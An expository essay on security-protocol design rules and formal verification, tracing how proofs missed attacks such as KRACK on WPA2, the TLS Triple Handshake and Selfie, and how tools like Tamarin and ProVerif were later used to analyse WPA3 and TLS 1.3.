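Alice removes *a* to get *b*, which becomes the key she shares with Bob. Charlie, who has recorded *b*³, wants the key too. He picks a number *c* and sends the server *b*³*c*³, which is the cube of *bc*. His accomplice David sends *d*³. The server extracts both cube roots, so Charlie doesn't have to, and returns *bc* ⊕ *d*. Charlie knows *d* from David, so he recovers *bc* and divides by *c* to get *b*.

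Another rule is not to assume that anyone else will keep a secret, except possibly the authorities that certify public keys. Burmester broke several protocols that made this assumption, including one by Goss that the German railways apparently used. An attacker can take a number *z* from a conversation she has recorded between Bob and someone else, and send it to Bob. Bob then computes a session key *u* ⊕ *z*^*x*, where *x* is his private key and *u* is a number the attacker can also work out. If Bob later lets that old session key leak, she learns *z*^*x*, which is part of the key to the recorded conversation. A similar attack on the other person gives her the rest.

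Burmester blamed the leaked keys, but the attack is equally an example of Bob acting as an oracle. Anderson and Needham were content for their rules to overlap, which helps designers because a problem missed under one rule may be caught under another. Lowe's attack also falls under both rules, since Alice acts as an oracle when she decrypts Bob's nonce for Charlie, and Bob relies on her to keep it secret. But she cannot simply refuse to decrypt things for strangers, because the protocol requires her to prove her identity that way.

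Their most general rule is to be explicit about names, freshness, starting assumptions and goals, and about any mathematical property of the encryption that an attacker could use. Simmons's attack, for example, uses the fact that the product of two cubes is a cube.

Anderson and Needham thought explicitness would also help with proofs. They wrote that attackers had broken "quite a few" protocols with security proofs, typically because of an assumption that nobody had made explicit. For instance, Desmedt and Burmester defeated one such protocol by showing that an opponent need not behave in the convenient way its proof required. Rules of thumb make the designer consider the system from several angles, so an assumption is less likely to go unnoticed.

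The BAN proof of the Needham–Schroeder protocol supports this, although Burrows, Abadi and Needham did write down the assumption that *Nb* was a secret between Alice and Bob. The assumption lacked a justification, and a reviewer applying the rule about other people's secrets would have known to ask for one.

A designer can also overestimate a safeguard that is written down in full, so Anderson and Needham advise accounting for every bit. They describe a banking standard, ISO 11166, whose messages include a 56-bit counter to make forgery difficult. The recipient accepts any count higher than the last one and sends back a confirmation. An attacker who can block that confirmation can exploit the recipient's acceptance of skipped counts, and the 56 bits then provide about as much protection as one bit.

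### Syverson's counterexamples

In 1996 Paul Syverson of the US Naval Research Laboratory gave a talk on the limits of such rules. According to the IEEE report on the conference, he presented protocols that broke several of them but appeared secure. He advised checking why a rule exists before relying on it, and then, where a design breaks a rule, checking whether this causes an actual problem.

Syverson and Cervesato (2001), in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, go over some of his cases. One concerns Anderson and Needham's advice to sign a message before encrypting it, since a signature on encrypted data does not show that the signer knew what the data said. In a coin toss over a network, that ignorance is essential:

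1. Alice encrypts "Heads" and "Tails" under a key *k*, signs both results and sends them to Bob.
2. Bob picks one of the two, signs it and sends it back.
3. Alice signs *k* and sends it to Bob, who can now see what he picked.

Bob has to sign something he cannot read, because if he could read it, he could choose the outcome. The signatures stop either party from denying their part afterwards. Similarly, in digital cash, a bank signs coins it cannot see so that it cannot trace them to customers.

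Whether the usual order matters depends on what the signature is for. In *Two Facets of Authentication*, Abadi (1998) distinguishes taking responsibility for a message from getting credit for it, and notes that a protocol may be adequate for only one of these. For example, if Charlie replaces Alice's signature on a sealed competition entry with his own, he takes responsibility for the entry, but he should not get the prize.

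A more surprising counterexample is Encrypted Key Exchange (EKE), by Bellovin and Merritt, which works only if the messages are not explicit. Alice and Bob share only a password, which may be easy to guess. Alice uses it to encrypt a newly made public key and sends the result to Bob, who replies with a session key encrypted under both her public key and the password. An eavesdropper can try every likely password on a recorded message, but each attempt produces a string that looks random, so the eavesdropper can't tell which guess was right. If a designer followed the rule and added names or a label saying "public key", only the correct password would produce readable text, and the attacker could use that to check guesses.

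Strict standards can also make harmless events look like attacks. Roscoe defined a protocol run as correct only if every message agrees with the specification, including the order of events. Lowe pointed out that an intruder could violate this definition merely by delaying one of two messages from a server, so that Bob received his before Alice received hers. Syverson and Cervesato report a debate over whether such a failure is an attack in any practical sense. Breaking a design rule also proves little until someone can say what an intruder gains. Anderson and Needham themselves cautioned that a system built on a weak protocol may have other controls that make up for the weakness.

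### Warnings that worked, and an attempt at a guarantee

A missing name is a useful warning sign, and it has led three groups of designers to change their protocols. Woo and Lam accepted that their protocol was flawed after Abadi and Needham contacted them. Lu and Sundareshan published a correction to their protocol, which had never sent either party a message containing the other's name. Netscape also corrected its protocol. These cases don't show how often a protocol that breaks the naming rule is unsafe, because Abadi and Needham chose their examples to illustrate the rule.

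Later researchers tried to make messages explicit enough to provide a guarantee. In what Syverson and Cervesato call a fail-stop protocol, interference with any message prevents every later message that depends on it, so an attacker who alters messages learns no more secrets than one who only listens. The recipe for such a protocol applies the rules of thumb strictly. Every message includes the sender, the recipient, the protocol and its version, a sequence number and proof of freshness, all encrypted under a key that the two parties share. Participants ignore anything unexpected and stop if a message is late. Syverson and Cervesato had no formal proof that the recipe is enough, but thought it "should be clear by inspection".

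Even if it is enough, it guarantees less than a user might expect. Syverson and Cervesato give an example in which a server distributes a key to Alice and Bob, and all five messages follow the recipe. The server's message to Bob contains the new key and Bob's name, but not Alice's, so Bob can be sure that the message is genuine, recent and meant for him and still not know whom he is about to talk to. A reviewer applying Abadi and Needham's naming rule would catch the omission, but only if they knew that the message was supposed to tell Bob who shares the key. Adding a name would not be enough either, because the server could give Bob the wrong one and the protocol would still be fail-stop.

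## Wi-Fi's WPA2 handshake: proved secure in 2005, broken in 2017

A security proof is supposed to rule out unknown mistakes as well as the known ones that design rules warn about. Researchers at Stanford University published such a proof in 2005 for WPA2, the protocol that protects a large share of the world's Wi-Fi networks. It covered the handshake in which a device and a network agree on a key. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could make devices encrypt data unsafely and then read it, without learning the password. Their attack, KRACK (key reinstallation attack), does not contradict the proof.

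### Four messages and a packet number

A client, such as a phone, connects to an access point, which is usually part of a router. Both already have a master key *P*, which on a home network they compute from the Wi-Fi password. The handshake gives them a new session key *K* and lets each check that the other has *P*. The access point generates a nonce *Na*, and the client generates a nonce *Nc*. The access point numbers its handshake messages with a counter *r* so the client can reject old ones.

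1. Access point to client: *Na*, *r*
2. Client to access point: *Nc*, *r*
3. Access point to client: {*G*}*K*, *r* + 1
4. Client to access point: *r* + 1

After message 1, the client can compute *K* from *P*, the two nonces and the two devices' addresses. The access point can do the same after message 2. Messages 2, 3 and 4 contain a code computed with *K*, which shows that the sender knows *K* and that nobody has altered the message. Message 3 delivers *G*, a group key that the access point shares with all its clients for broadcasts, and message 4 confirms that message 3 arrived.

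After a device computes *K*, it must install the key before encrypting data with it. Installing the key means passing it to the part of the system that encrypts traffic. The client installs *K* after receiving message 3 and replying with message 4. The access point installs *K* when message 4 arrives.

From then on, the sender gives every frame (a packet of data) the next number in a sequence. It uses *K* and the packet number to generate a string of random-looking bits, the keystream, and combines this with the data by exclusive-or. The packet number is a nonce, because the sender must never use the same number twice with the same key. Suppose it does, so that two frames *m*₁ and *m*₂ get the same keystream *s*. An eavesdropper records

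*c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *s* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *s*

and computes *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂. The keystream has cancelled out, so anyone who can guess the contents of one frame can read the other.

Installing a key resets the packet number to its starting value. This is harmless with a new key, because no frame has used it yet, but if the key is already in use, the numbers repeat.

### What the 2005 proof established

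WPA2 is based on IEEE 802.11i, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the amendment's parts correct one at a time: the TLS exchange that some organisations use to set up the master key, the four-way handshake, and a shorter handshake that distributes new group keys. It then combined the results using a logic designed for combining proofs.

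Stanford Security Lab's web page *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)* lists authentication and secrecy as the properties proved for 802.11i. Authentication means that a client and an access point that complete the handshake are talking to each other, and secrecy means that no attacker learns their keys. The proof is in the symbolic model. The lecture slides *Proving IEEE 802.11i Secure* (2008), by Sundararajan, who co-wrote the proof, summarise the result as "properties listed in the standard are satisfied". Those properties include keeping unauthorised devices off the network and keeping keys fresh and secret.

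Engineers had good reasons to trust the handshake. In its wider work on 802.11i, the Stanford group had found serious vulnerabilities, and the standards body had adopted its fixes. *The Security Proof of a 4-Way Handshake Protocol in IEEE 802.11i* gave a separate proof in a different framework. Researchers had also proved that CCMP, which became the most widely used way of encrypting the data itself, is secure as long as no packet number repeats under one key. Nobody found a weakness in the handshake's design for 14 years after its introduction in 2003.

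### Installing the same key twice

Radio messages sometimes get lost, so if message 4 does not arrive, the access point resends message 3 with a higher value of *r*. A client that follows the standard accepts the repeat even if it has already finished the handshake. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a summary of the 2017 research, Vanhoef calls the resulting attack "rather trivial in hindsight".

1. The attacker imitates the access point on another radio channel and relays messages between the client and the real one. This position allows the attacker to block messages, but not to decrypt them.
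2. The attacker relays messages 1 to 3 unchanged and holds back message 4.
3. The client has sent message 4, so it installs *K* and starts sending data in frames numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.
4. The access point is still waiting for message 4, so it sends message 3 again, and the attacker passes it on.
5. The client installs *K* a second time and starts numbering from 1 again. The attacker now has pairs of frames encrypted with the same keystream.

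The second message 3 passes the client's checks against forgery and replay because the real access point sent it, with a valid code and a new counter value.

With CCMP, an attacker can decrypt frames and replay old ones, which is enough to take over an unencrypted web connection and insert malicious content. Connections with their own encryption, such as TLS, have a second layer of protection. With TKIP and GCMP, two other encryption methods that Wi-Fi devices may use, repeated numbers also let the attacker forge frames.

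The worst variant affected Linux and Android 6.0 or later. When the client installed the key a second time, it installed an all-zero key instead, which an attacker can use without further work. Vanhoef traces this to a remark in the standard suggesting that devices clear parts of the session key from memory after installing it. Vanhoef and Piessens counted about 31% of Android devices as vulnerable to this variant in their original 2017 paper.

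Every Wi-Fi device tested was vulnerable to some form of KRACK. Windows and Apple's iOS 10 escaped the attack on the four-way handshake only because they violated the standard by refusing retransmissions of message 3. Both were still vulnerable to a similar attack on the group key.

### A correct proof that covered too little

Vanhoef points out that KRACK does not violate the proven properties. The attacker does not learn *K* and cannot impersonate the client or the access point in a handshake. But the proofs did not model when a device should install the key, so they could not rule out a device installing it twice.

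Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the work of He and colleagues:

- They did not consider the properties of the encryption that protects the data, so a repeated packet number had no consequences.
- The only counter they modelled was the one for the group key, and they took it always to increase, which is not true of every device that follows the standard.
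- They modelled each participant as going through its steps in a straight line, without the return to an earlier step that resets the packet number.

Any one of these would have hidden KRACK, so a reviewer who corrected two of them in the model would still have missed the attack.

He and his colleagues wrote in their abstract that the proof held for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". A reader could easily have taken this to cover a client that receives message 3 twice. In fairness to them, 802.11i had no state machine for the client, which is a diagram of its possible states and the events that move it between them. It had only pseudo-code that explained how to process certain messages but not when. A later amendment added this diagram, which lets a client that has finished the handshake accept another message 3.

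The handshake proof showed that *K* stays secret, and the CCMP proof showed that *K* protects data if packet numbers do not repeat. Nobody had proved that a device running the handshake would keep the numbers from repeating. This condition needed its own argument, as did the BAN proof's assumption that *Nb* was a secret between Alice and Bob.

A better model alone might not have exposed the problem. In *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties*, Singh, Moreira and colleagues (2020) built models that were vulnerable to KRACK and tested them against the security properties that the standard lists for the handshake. The models satisfied every property on the list, and the software reported a violation only after the researchers added a new one. The 2005 proof by He and colleagues had therefore established the kind of property that the standard called for,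 but the standard's list was inadequate.

A true theorem can give false confidence if it is about the wrong property or if its model leaves out an important mechanism. The WPA2 proof had both defects. People use Wi-Fi encryption to keep their data private, but a secret key protects that data only if devices use the key correctly. Anyone who took "proved secure" to mean that their data was private was assuming correct use, which the proof did not establish.

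### Patches that left some reinstallations possible

In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens proposed the obvious repair, that a client should not reset the packet number when it receives a key it has already installed. According to Cremers and colleagues, Vanhoef and Piessens gave only an informal argument that this would work. The IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure.

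A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) got around both versions in *Release the Kraken*. Their attack uses a power-saving mode in which a client receives no group keys while it sleeps and collects the current one when it wakes. By combining these wake-up messages with handshakes, which also deliver group keys, the attacker lets the victim install a new group key and then gets it to reinstall an older one. A check against the key currently in use does not catch this, because the older key is no longer in use. The attack is less serious than the original because it lets the attacker replay old broadcast messages but does not expose the client's own traffic.

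Vanhoef and Piessens also searched the standard systematically for other features that install keys. They found two more vulnerable handshakes, one for connecting quickly to a new network and one for linking two devices directly, for example to stream video to a television. They made the original attack easier against systems that reject an unencrypted message 3 once they have a key, by getting the access point to send an encrypted one.

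Vanhoef and Piessens audited manufacturers' patches and open-source code and found further mistakes. Some access points accepted replayed copies of message 4, so an attacker could cause a key reinstallation without first getting between the two devices. Other devices reused their handshake nonces when renewing a session key, and some accepted every replayed broadcast. They concluded that preventing reinstallations was "harder than expected" and recommended modelling the standard formally.

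This is a discouraging record for informal arguments. The people who argued for the first patch had discovered the attack and understood it better than anyone, yet their argument held for only about a year. Each patch blocked the known route to reinstalling a key, but the standard contained others that nobody had yet identified. Cremers and colleagues wrote that confidence in the next round of patches rested on "the hope that no one has found yet another attack variant".

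### Modelling encryption that can fail

Cremers and colleagues set out to replace that hope with a proof. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks in the symbolic model and can also prove that there are none. Since encryption in that model is normally perfect, a repeated packet number does no harm. They therefore gave the attacker an extra rule. If {*M*}*K*,*n* means *M* encrypted under key *K* with packet number *n*, the rule is:

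- from {*M*₁}*K*,*n* and {*M*₂}*K*,*n*, where *M*₁ and *M*₂ differ, the attacker obtains *K*.

This exaggerates the danger, because repeating a number under CCMP exposes data but not the key. The exaggeration is safe, since a protocol that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands the weaker one. The rule also means that a successful KRACK attack reveals *K* in this model, which violates the familiar property that *K* stays secret. Cremers and colleagues therefore caught the attack by making the attacker stronger, without the extra property that Singh and colleagues had added.

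The rest of the model is much closer to the standard than the 2005 model was. It has seven kinds of state machine, covering both handshakes, the creation of group keys and the power-saving mode. Any number of devices can run any number of sessions, and messages can be lost and resent. The model queues outgoing messages because a device may change keys between writing a message and encrypting it. One of the 2018 attacks depended on such a change.

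Without patches, the model is vulnerable to KRACK. Cremers and colleagues then added two countermeasures: a client never resets the packet number of an installed key, and it deletes the group key before going to sleep. With these in place, they proved that the master, session and group keys stay secret. They also proved that the four-way handshake authenticates both sides, with each completed run on one side matching exactly one run on the other. These results hold even if the attacker knows other clients' master keys, except for the secrecy of group keys, because one compromised client would be enough to reveal them.

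The proof consists of about 70 intermediate and final statements. Tamarin checks them in around two hours on an eight-core machine, although three needed human guidance. Nearly all of that time goes on two statements that devices never repeat a packet number, which is the part that earlier analyses had left out. Medinger, Kiesl and Cremers put the human effort at "around 12 person-months" in their conference slides, also titled *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*. They said that they spent much of it on understanding the standard, which is more than three thousand pages long.

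The proof still leaves open whether a patched client can be made to reinstall a group key, a question the 2018 paper raised. Cremers and colleagues found no way to do this but did not prove it impossible, and they left the question for future work. Their result therefore shows that broadcasts stay secret, but it does not rule out replays of them.

The proof is also limited because it models the standard, not particular products. For instance, a flaw called Kr00k caused some Wi-Fi chips to keep transmitting data after a client had disconnected. The standard does not allow this, so the flaw did not contradict the proof. WPA2's design also still lets an attacker record a handshake and test password guesses against it. Cremers and colleagues stated these limits and listed six modelling assumptions, including that a session never runs its two kinds of handshake at the same time. An engineer can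 check each of these assumptions against a real device more easily than a one-line claim that the handshake is secure.

### WPA3 and its two descriptions

WPA3, introduced in 2018, changes how a password-protected network produces its master key. It uses an exchange called Simultaneous Authentication of Equals (SAE), which prevents an attacker from testing password guesses against recorded traffic. In *What a Mesh* (March 2026), Metere, Lilli and colleagues formally analysed SAE as the 2020 edition of the standard defines it. They note that SAE itself has no key reinstallation. But WPA3 devices still run the four-way handshake after SAE supplies the master key, so the WPA2 patches still matter.

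The standard describes SAE twice, once as an exchange of messages and once as a state machine inside a single device. Metere and colleagues modelled each description separately. In the message model, they found a reflection attack using the protocol verifier ProVerif. The attacker blocks Alice's messages to Bob and sends them back to her, and she accepts her own messages as proof that Bob knows the password.

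Researchers had known of this attack since at least February 2015, when a published description of the exchange included a check against it. The check was missing when SAE entered the Wi-Fi standard in 2016, and several products remained vulnerable until 2019. By 2020 the standard's state machine included a version of the check, but the standard treats the state machine as an optional example, so a programmer who worked only from the message description could still build a vulnerable device. When Metere and colleagues added the check to their message-level model, ProVerif no longer found an attack on authentication.

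They found a different problem in the state machine, using a toolset called ASMETA. An invalid opening message could leave a session stuck with its timeout timer switched off. The standard allows only one unfinished session for each device address, so an attacker could use a stuck session to keep the real owner of an address off the network. ProVerif could not have found this, because it is not suited to checking whether a system keeps running. The ASMETA model contained no attacker, so it could not have revealed the reflection attack.

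The two descriptions also differed on networks with several passwords. The message description let each device require a different password, in which case the exchange would fail and the devices might retry indefinitely. The state machine did not allow this.

Metere and colleagues found more than 20 previously undocumented issues, not all of which lead to practical attacks. They proposed 25 corrections to the IEEE working group, which accepted 19. Its members acknowledged that the other six addressed distinct issues but thought those issues too unlikely to justify changing the standard. The latest edition, published in 2025, includes the accepted corrections.

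Their message-level model replaces the counter in SAE's confirmation messages with a random value, because ProVerif could not handle real counting. They argue that this hides only implementation problems, such as what happens when the counter runs out, and that an attacker can see the counter anyway. They may well be right, but He and colleagues had also left out counters, and that omission helped hide KRACK.

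## TLS 1.3: formal analysis before deployment

Both WPA2 proofs, in 2005 and 2020, came after the protocol was in use. With TLS 1.3, researchers analysed the drafts while the designers could still change them. TLS encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. It grew out of SSL, the Netscape protocol in which Abadi and Needham had found that a name was missing.

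With earlier versions of TLS, programmers patched the main software libraries after someone published an attack. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standard, then put a longer-term fix into an extension or the next version. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi (2017), in *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate*, call this an "attack-patch-attack cycle". Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2017), in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, consider this approach reasonable until 2011, because practical attacks were rare. After that, attacks came too often for it to work.

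### Renegotiation and the Triple Handshake

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. In older versions, either side could later ask for another handshake on the same connection, which is called renegotiation. A website might do this when a visitor opens a restricted page and has to show a certificate of their own.

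The new handshake travelled inside the encrypted connection, which sounds safe, but nothing in it referred to the handshake before it. Rescorla, Ray and colleagues (2010), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension*, describe the attack that Ray had published in 2009:

1. Alice's browser starts a handshake with Bob's web server. Charlie controls the network between them and holds her messages back.
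2. Charlie opens his own connection to Bob and sends the beginning of a request.
3. Charlie passes Alice's handshake to Bob through that connection. Alice thinks it is her first handshake with Bob, while Bob thinks his existing client is renegotiating.
4. Alice and Bob now share keys that Charlie does not know, but Bob treats Charlie's data as the start of whatever Alice sends next.

If Alice's browser then sends a cookie that identifies her, Bob may carry out Charlie's request in her name.

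The 2010 extension fixed this with values that TLS already computed. Each side ends a handshake with a "Finished" message, which contains a check value calculated from the handshake's messages and its secret. Under the extension, a renegotiation must include the check values from the previous handshake. Alice is connecting for the first time and has none to send, but Bob expects the values from his handshake with Charlie, so he ends the connection.

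*Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2014) showed that the party at the other end of a connection can change, which had seemed to be ruled out. The attack also uses resumption, a shortcut for clients returning to a server they have visited recently. The two sides reuse the master secret from their earlier session and skip the certificates. Suppose Alice uses the same client certificate with Charlie's server and with Bob's.

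1. Full handshake: Alice connects to Charlie, who connects to Bob and copies each side's nonce to the other. In the simplest version, Alice encrypts a secret for Charlie, and he decrypts it and encrypts it again for Bob. Both connections now have the same master secret. Their check values still differ, because Charlie and Bob have different certificates.
2. Resumption: Alice reconnects to Charlie, who forwards all the messages between her and Bob unchanged. This exchange contains no certificates, so the check values now match as well.
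3. Renegotiation: Charlie sends Bob a request that requires a client certificate. Bob asks to renegotiate, and Charlie relays the new handshake between him and Alice. The previous check values agree, so the 2010 extension raises no alarm. Alice signs, and Bob attributes Charlie's request to her.

In the last step Alice's software sees the server's certificate change from Charlie's to Bob's, but TLS allowed that.

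Each feature looks sound by itself. After the full handshake, Alice and Bob both know they are connected to Charlie, so he gains nothing yet from giving them the same keys. Resumption confirms that the two ends have the same master secret, which means they took part in the same session if both are honest. The 2010 extension ties a renegotiation to the handshake before it, but it depends on different connections having different check values, and resumption allows Charlie to make those values equal.

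Charlie also begins Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol by re-encrypting Alice's secret for Bob, and the underlying omission is similar. Adam Langley wrote on the blog ImperialViolet (2014) that the TLS handshake "hashes in too little information, and always has". The master secret did not depend on whose certificate the client had seen. Langley advised people not to panic, and the researchers who found the TLS attack proposed extensions to fix the omission.

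By this time cryptographers had proofs for both main parts of TLS, the handshake and the layer that encrypts data afterwards. These proofs had taken years because the designers of TLS had not planned for them. According to Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi, the proofs covered only certain modes and did not account for flaws that arise when features interact. The Triple Handshake is one such flaw, so it did not contradict the proofs.

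### ProVerif, Tamarin and CryptoVerif

Extending those handwritten proofs to every combination of features would have taken too much work, so researchers turned to software. Unlike FDR, the newer tools can consider any number of runs. Cortier and Kremer explain in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* that checking a protocol's security then becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can do it for every protocol. A tool may therefore run forever or need human help.

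ProVerif works in the symbolic model. The user writes a short program for each role, such as client and server, and a rule for each cryptographic function. The user then lists the properties to check, for instance that the attacker cannot compute a certain key, or that whenever a client accepts a session, the server has a matching one. ProVerif translates this and the attacker's powers into if-then statements, and combines them to look for an attack. If it finishes, it reports that the property is true, that it is false (with a counterexample), or that the result is inconclusive.

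Tamarin, which Cremers later used for the WPA2 proof, also works in the symbolic model. Its user describes the protocol as a set of rules for what a participant can do in a given state. One rule might let a TLS client generate a nonce, send its opening message and remember what it sent. The user writes each security property as a statement about every possible sequence of events, and Tamarin returns either a proof of the property or a sequence that violates it. For a protocol as large as TLS 1.3, the user also has to inspect unfinished proofs and supply intermediate statements as hints.

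CryptoVerif does not assume perfect cryptography. Messages and keys are strings of bits, and the attacker is any program that runs in a reasonable time and may guess. The user writes the roles much as in ProVerif, and adds precise assumptions about the cryptography, such as how little an attacker can learn from an encrypted message. CryptoVerif then tries to transform the protocol, in small steps, into one that is trivially secure, for example because it uses random bits in place of the real key. If step *i* changes the attacker's chance of success by at most *ε*ᵢ, then

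*p*(real) ≤ *p*(trivial) + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₙ

where *p* is that chance. When all the terms on the right are tiny, the real protocol is secure under the stated assumptions. CryptoVerif returns the proof if it finds one, often with human guidance. If it fails, the user doesn't learn whether an attack exists.

Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi used ProVerif to find attacks quickly in large models, and CryptoVerif to get stronger guarantees with more work.

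### Finding attacks on the drafts

The IETF began work on TLS 1.3 in spring 2014 and invited researchers to analyse it before publication. The analysis was difficult because the design kept changing. Basin, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes a Village*, count 28 drafts, and some analyses were out of date within months.

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled draft 10 in Tamarin. They proved that it met its goals for authentication and secret keys, however many sessions ran at once and in whatever combination. They then added a mechanism that the working group was planning, which would let a server ask for the client's certificate after the handshake. This was one of the jobs that renegotiation had done, and the researchers found an attack much like the Triple Handshake:

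1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Alice and Charlie keep a key *K*₁ for resuming their session, and Charlie and Bob keep a key *K*₂.
2. Alice resumes her session with Charlie while he resumes his with Bob. Charlie passes their nonces across, and computes the Finished messages separately with *K*₁ and *K*₂.
3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires a client certificate, and relays Bob's demand for one to Alice. She signs a hash of her handshake messages, and Charlie sends the signature on to Bob, who takes him for Alice.

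The hash left out the Finished messages, which differed between the two connections because Charlie had computed them with different keys. Everything the hash did cover was the same on both, so Bob accepted a signature that Alice had meant for Charlie.

In draft 11, the working group made the client sign the Finished message too. Someone had already suggested this change, but the group had not known that security depended on it. A reviewer who followed Abadi and Needham's advice might have noticed that Alice's signature did not identify the session it belonged to. The analysis also showed exactly what an attacker could do with the omission, which is a much stronger reason to change a standard.

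Two broader analyses followed in 2017. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi studied whether draft 18 of TLS 1.3 would be safe on a server that also supported TLS 1.2, as many would. Attackers had often used downgrade attacks, which trick both sides into choosing an old version or weak cryptography, so the researchers let the attacker in their ProVerif model exploit weak algorithms. For example, Diffie–Hellman, a common method of agreeing on a key, is weak when it uses a mathematical group that is too small. In the model, a weak group has only one element, so every exchange that uses it produces the same key, which the attacker knows.

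Their models reproduced known attacks and some unpublished ones, including two they had found in earlier drafts, in a feature that lets a returning client send data with its first message. Both had influenced the design. They also used CryptoVerif to produce the first machine-checked cryptographic proof for TLS 1.3. They wrote a working implementation, RefTLS, structured so that software could translate its core into a ProVerif model. This let them check the code as well as the design.

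Cremers, Horvat and colleagues built a new Tamarin model of draft 21, covering every kind of handshake and the mechanisms that run afterwards. They modelled six of the eight properties that the draft listed for the handshake, leaving out downgrade protection and identity hiding. They proved that the draft met most of its requirements, but found that a server could silently reject a client's certificate. The client could then believe that the server had accepted its identity when it had not, which could cause problems for an application that relied on both sides agreeing on whether the client was authenticated.

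Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi had missed this because their model did not include certificates requested after the handshake, but it did cover the downgrades that the Tamarin model left out. Having two independent teams was useful because their models had different gaps. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues also published a copy of the specification with notes on how they had modelled each part and what they had simplified. If the 2005 WPA2 proof had come with such a document, a reader could have seen that key installation was missing.

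### Selfie, an attack that the proofs missed

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in 2018. A year later, *Selfie*, by Drucker and Gueron, described an attack on one of the protocol's ways of proving identity. Two machines can skip certificates if someone has already installed the same secret, called a pre-shared key, on both. Suppose Alice and Bob share the key *K*, and each sometimes acts as a client and sometimes as a server.

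1. Alice, acting as a client, sends Bob an opening message that relies on *K*.
2. Charlie intercepts the message and sends it back to her.
3. Alice, acting as a server, checks the message with *K*, finds it valid and replies.
4. Charlie sends her reply back to her too, and continues until the handshake is complete.

Alice now believes that she is connected to Bob, but she is talking to herself. Charlie cannot read the conversation, and he never needed *K*. Alice reasoned that only Bob shares *K* with her, so a valid message must come from Bob. She overlooked that she could have sent it herself. Drucker and Gueron trace the problem to TLS not requiring the messages to identify the client and the server. They demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library.

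Reflection attacks were already well known, and researchers had analysed TLS 1.3 more thoroughly than any earlier version. In *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), Kobeissi explained how his own team's models had hidden this one:

- In the ProVerif models, a session counted as correctly authenticated if both ends belonged to the pair that owned the key. A client talking to itself met this condition.
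- In the CryptoVerif models, each key belonged to one client and one server with fixed roles. This ruled the attack out, but the TLS 1.3 specification did not contain that restriction.

In the ProVerif models, the property was too weak to exclude the attack. The CryptoVerif models assumed a condition that real systems did not have to meet. Kobeissi admits his team had "inadvertently" built in a protection the standard lacked.

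Kobeissi thought Selfie did little practical harm because clients rarely have any use for a connection to themselves. The application would most likely receive unexpected data, and the session would fail. As a co-author of one of the proofs, he had a reason to play down the attack, but his argument is convincing for ordinary web browsing, where browsers and servers have separate roles and normally use certificates. It is weaker for the networks Drucker and Gueron had in mind, where every machine acts as both client and server. If such a machine asked a partner to store a backup, for instance, it might end up keeping both copies itself.

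Kobeissi also argues that Selfie is a poor measure of the proofs' value, since the researchers set out to exclude much more damaging attacks and stated what their proofs covered. He is partly right. His team aimed to exclude attacks such as Logjam, which used weak Diffie–Hellman groups, and the Triple Handshake, and its analysis did exclude both. But researchers can state only the limits of a proof that they have noticed. The restriction to fixed roles was visible in the model, yet neither its writers nor the standard's designers had recognised that it mattered.

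Abadi and Needham's naming rule would have helped here. The messages need not name their sender, so a reviewer applying it would have had to ask whether anyone except Bob could produce a valid one, and might then have thought of Alice. As with the Needham–Schroeder protocol, though, the rule is easier to apply in hindsight.

Drucker and Gueron recommended either using such pre-shared keys only together with a server certificate or sharing each key between only one client and one server. Kobeissi doubted that anyone could enforce the second restriction. The IETF later published a method for preparing pre-shared keys for TLS 1.3, with an appendix called "Addressing Selfie". The method lets the two sides include their roles in the information from which they derive the key.

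### How far the practice has spread

Researchers who propose a new protocol based on TLS now often publish a formal analysis with it. *LURK-T* (2025), a protocol for using a private key held elsewhere, came with a handwritten cryptographic proof and a ProVerif analysis adapted from an existing model of TLS 1.3. *PRA-TLS* (October 2026) is a protocol for attestation, in which a machine proves what software it is running. Its designers modelled it in Tamarin against four goals, each paired with a kind of attack such as replay or forgery, and made the model public.

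The IETF TLS Working Group has made formal analysis part of its procedure. According to its *tls-fatt* page, a panel of experts advises on whether a proposed change needs a new analysis. The panel may recommend nothing, an update to a handwritten proof, or a model in a particular tool. The group does not have to follow this advice, and it can proceed if the panel does not respond in time.

Sardar (2026), in *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, reports that formal analysis found vulnerabilities in one proposal for attestation in TLS, and that the IETF set up a separate working group to deal with the problem. Sardar also complains that only a draft's authors may contact the panel directly, so an outside analyst cannot ask it for help. Another complaint is that a draft on password-based connections seemed close to its final review before the panel had assigned anyone to it. Sardar wants every substantial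 proposal to include a threat model, a diagram and its security goals in plain words, because otherwise an analyst has to guess what to prove.

Basin and colleagues describe another successful example, a Tamarin analysis of the 5G protocol by which a phone and its home network agree on a key. Understanding the standard took several person-months, longer than writing the model. The most serious flaw the analysis found could make the network confuse two customers and charge one for the other's usage. The standards body fixed all the reported flaws except one, which can reveal a user's identity and would require a deeper redesign.

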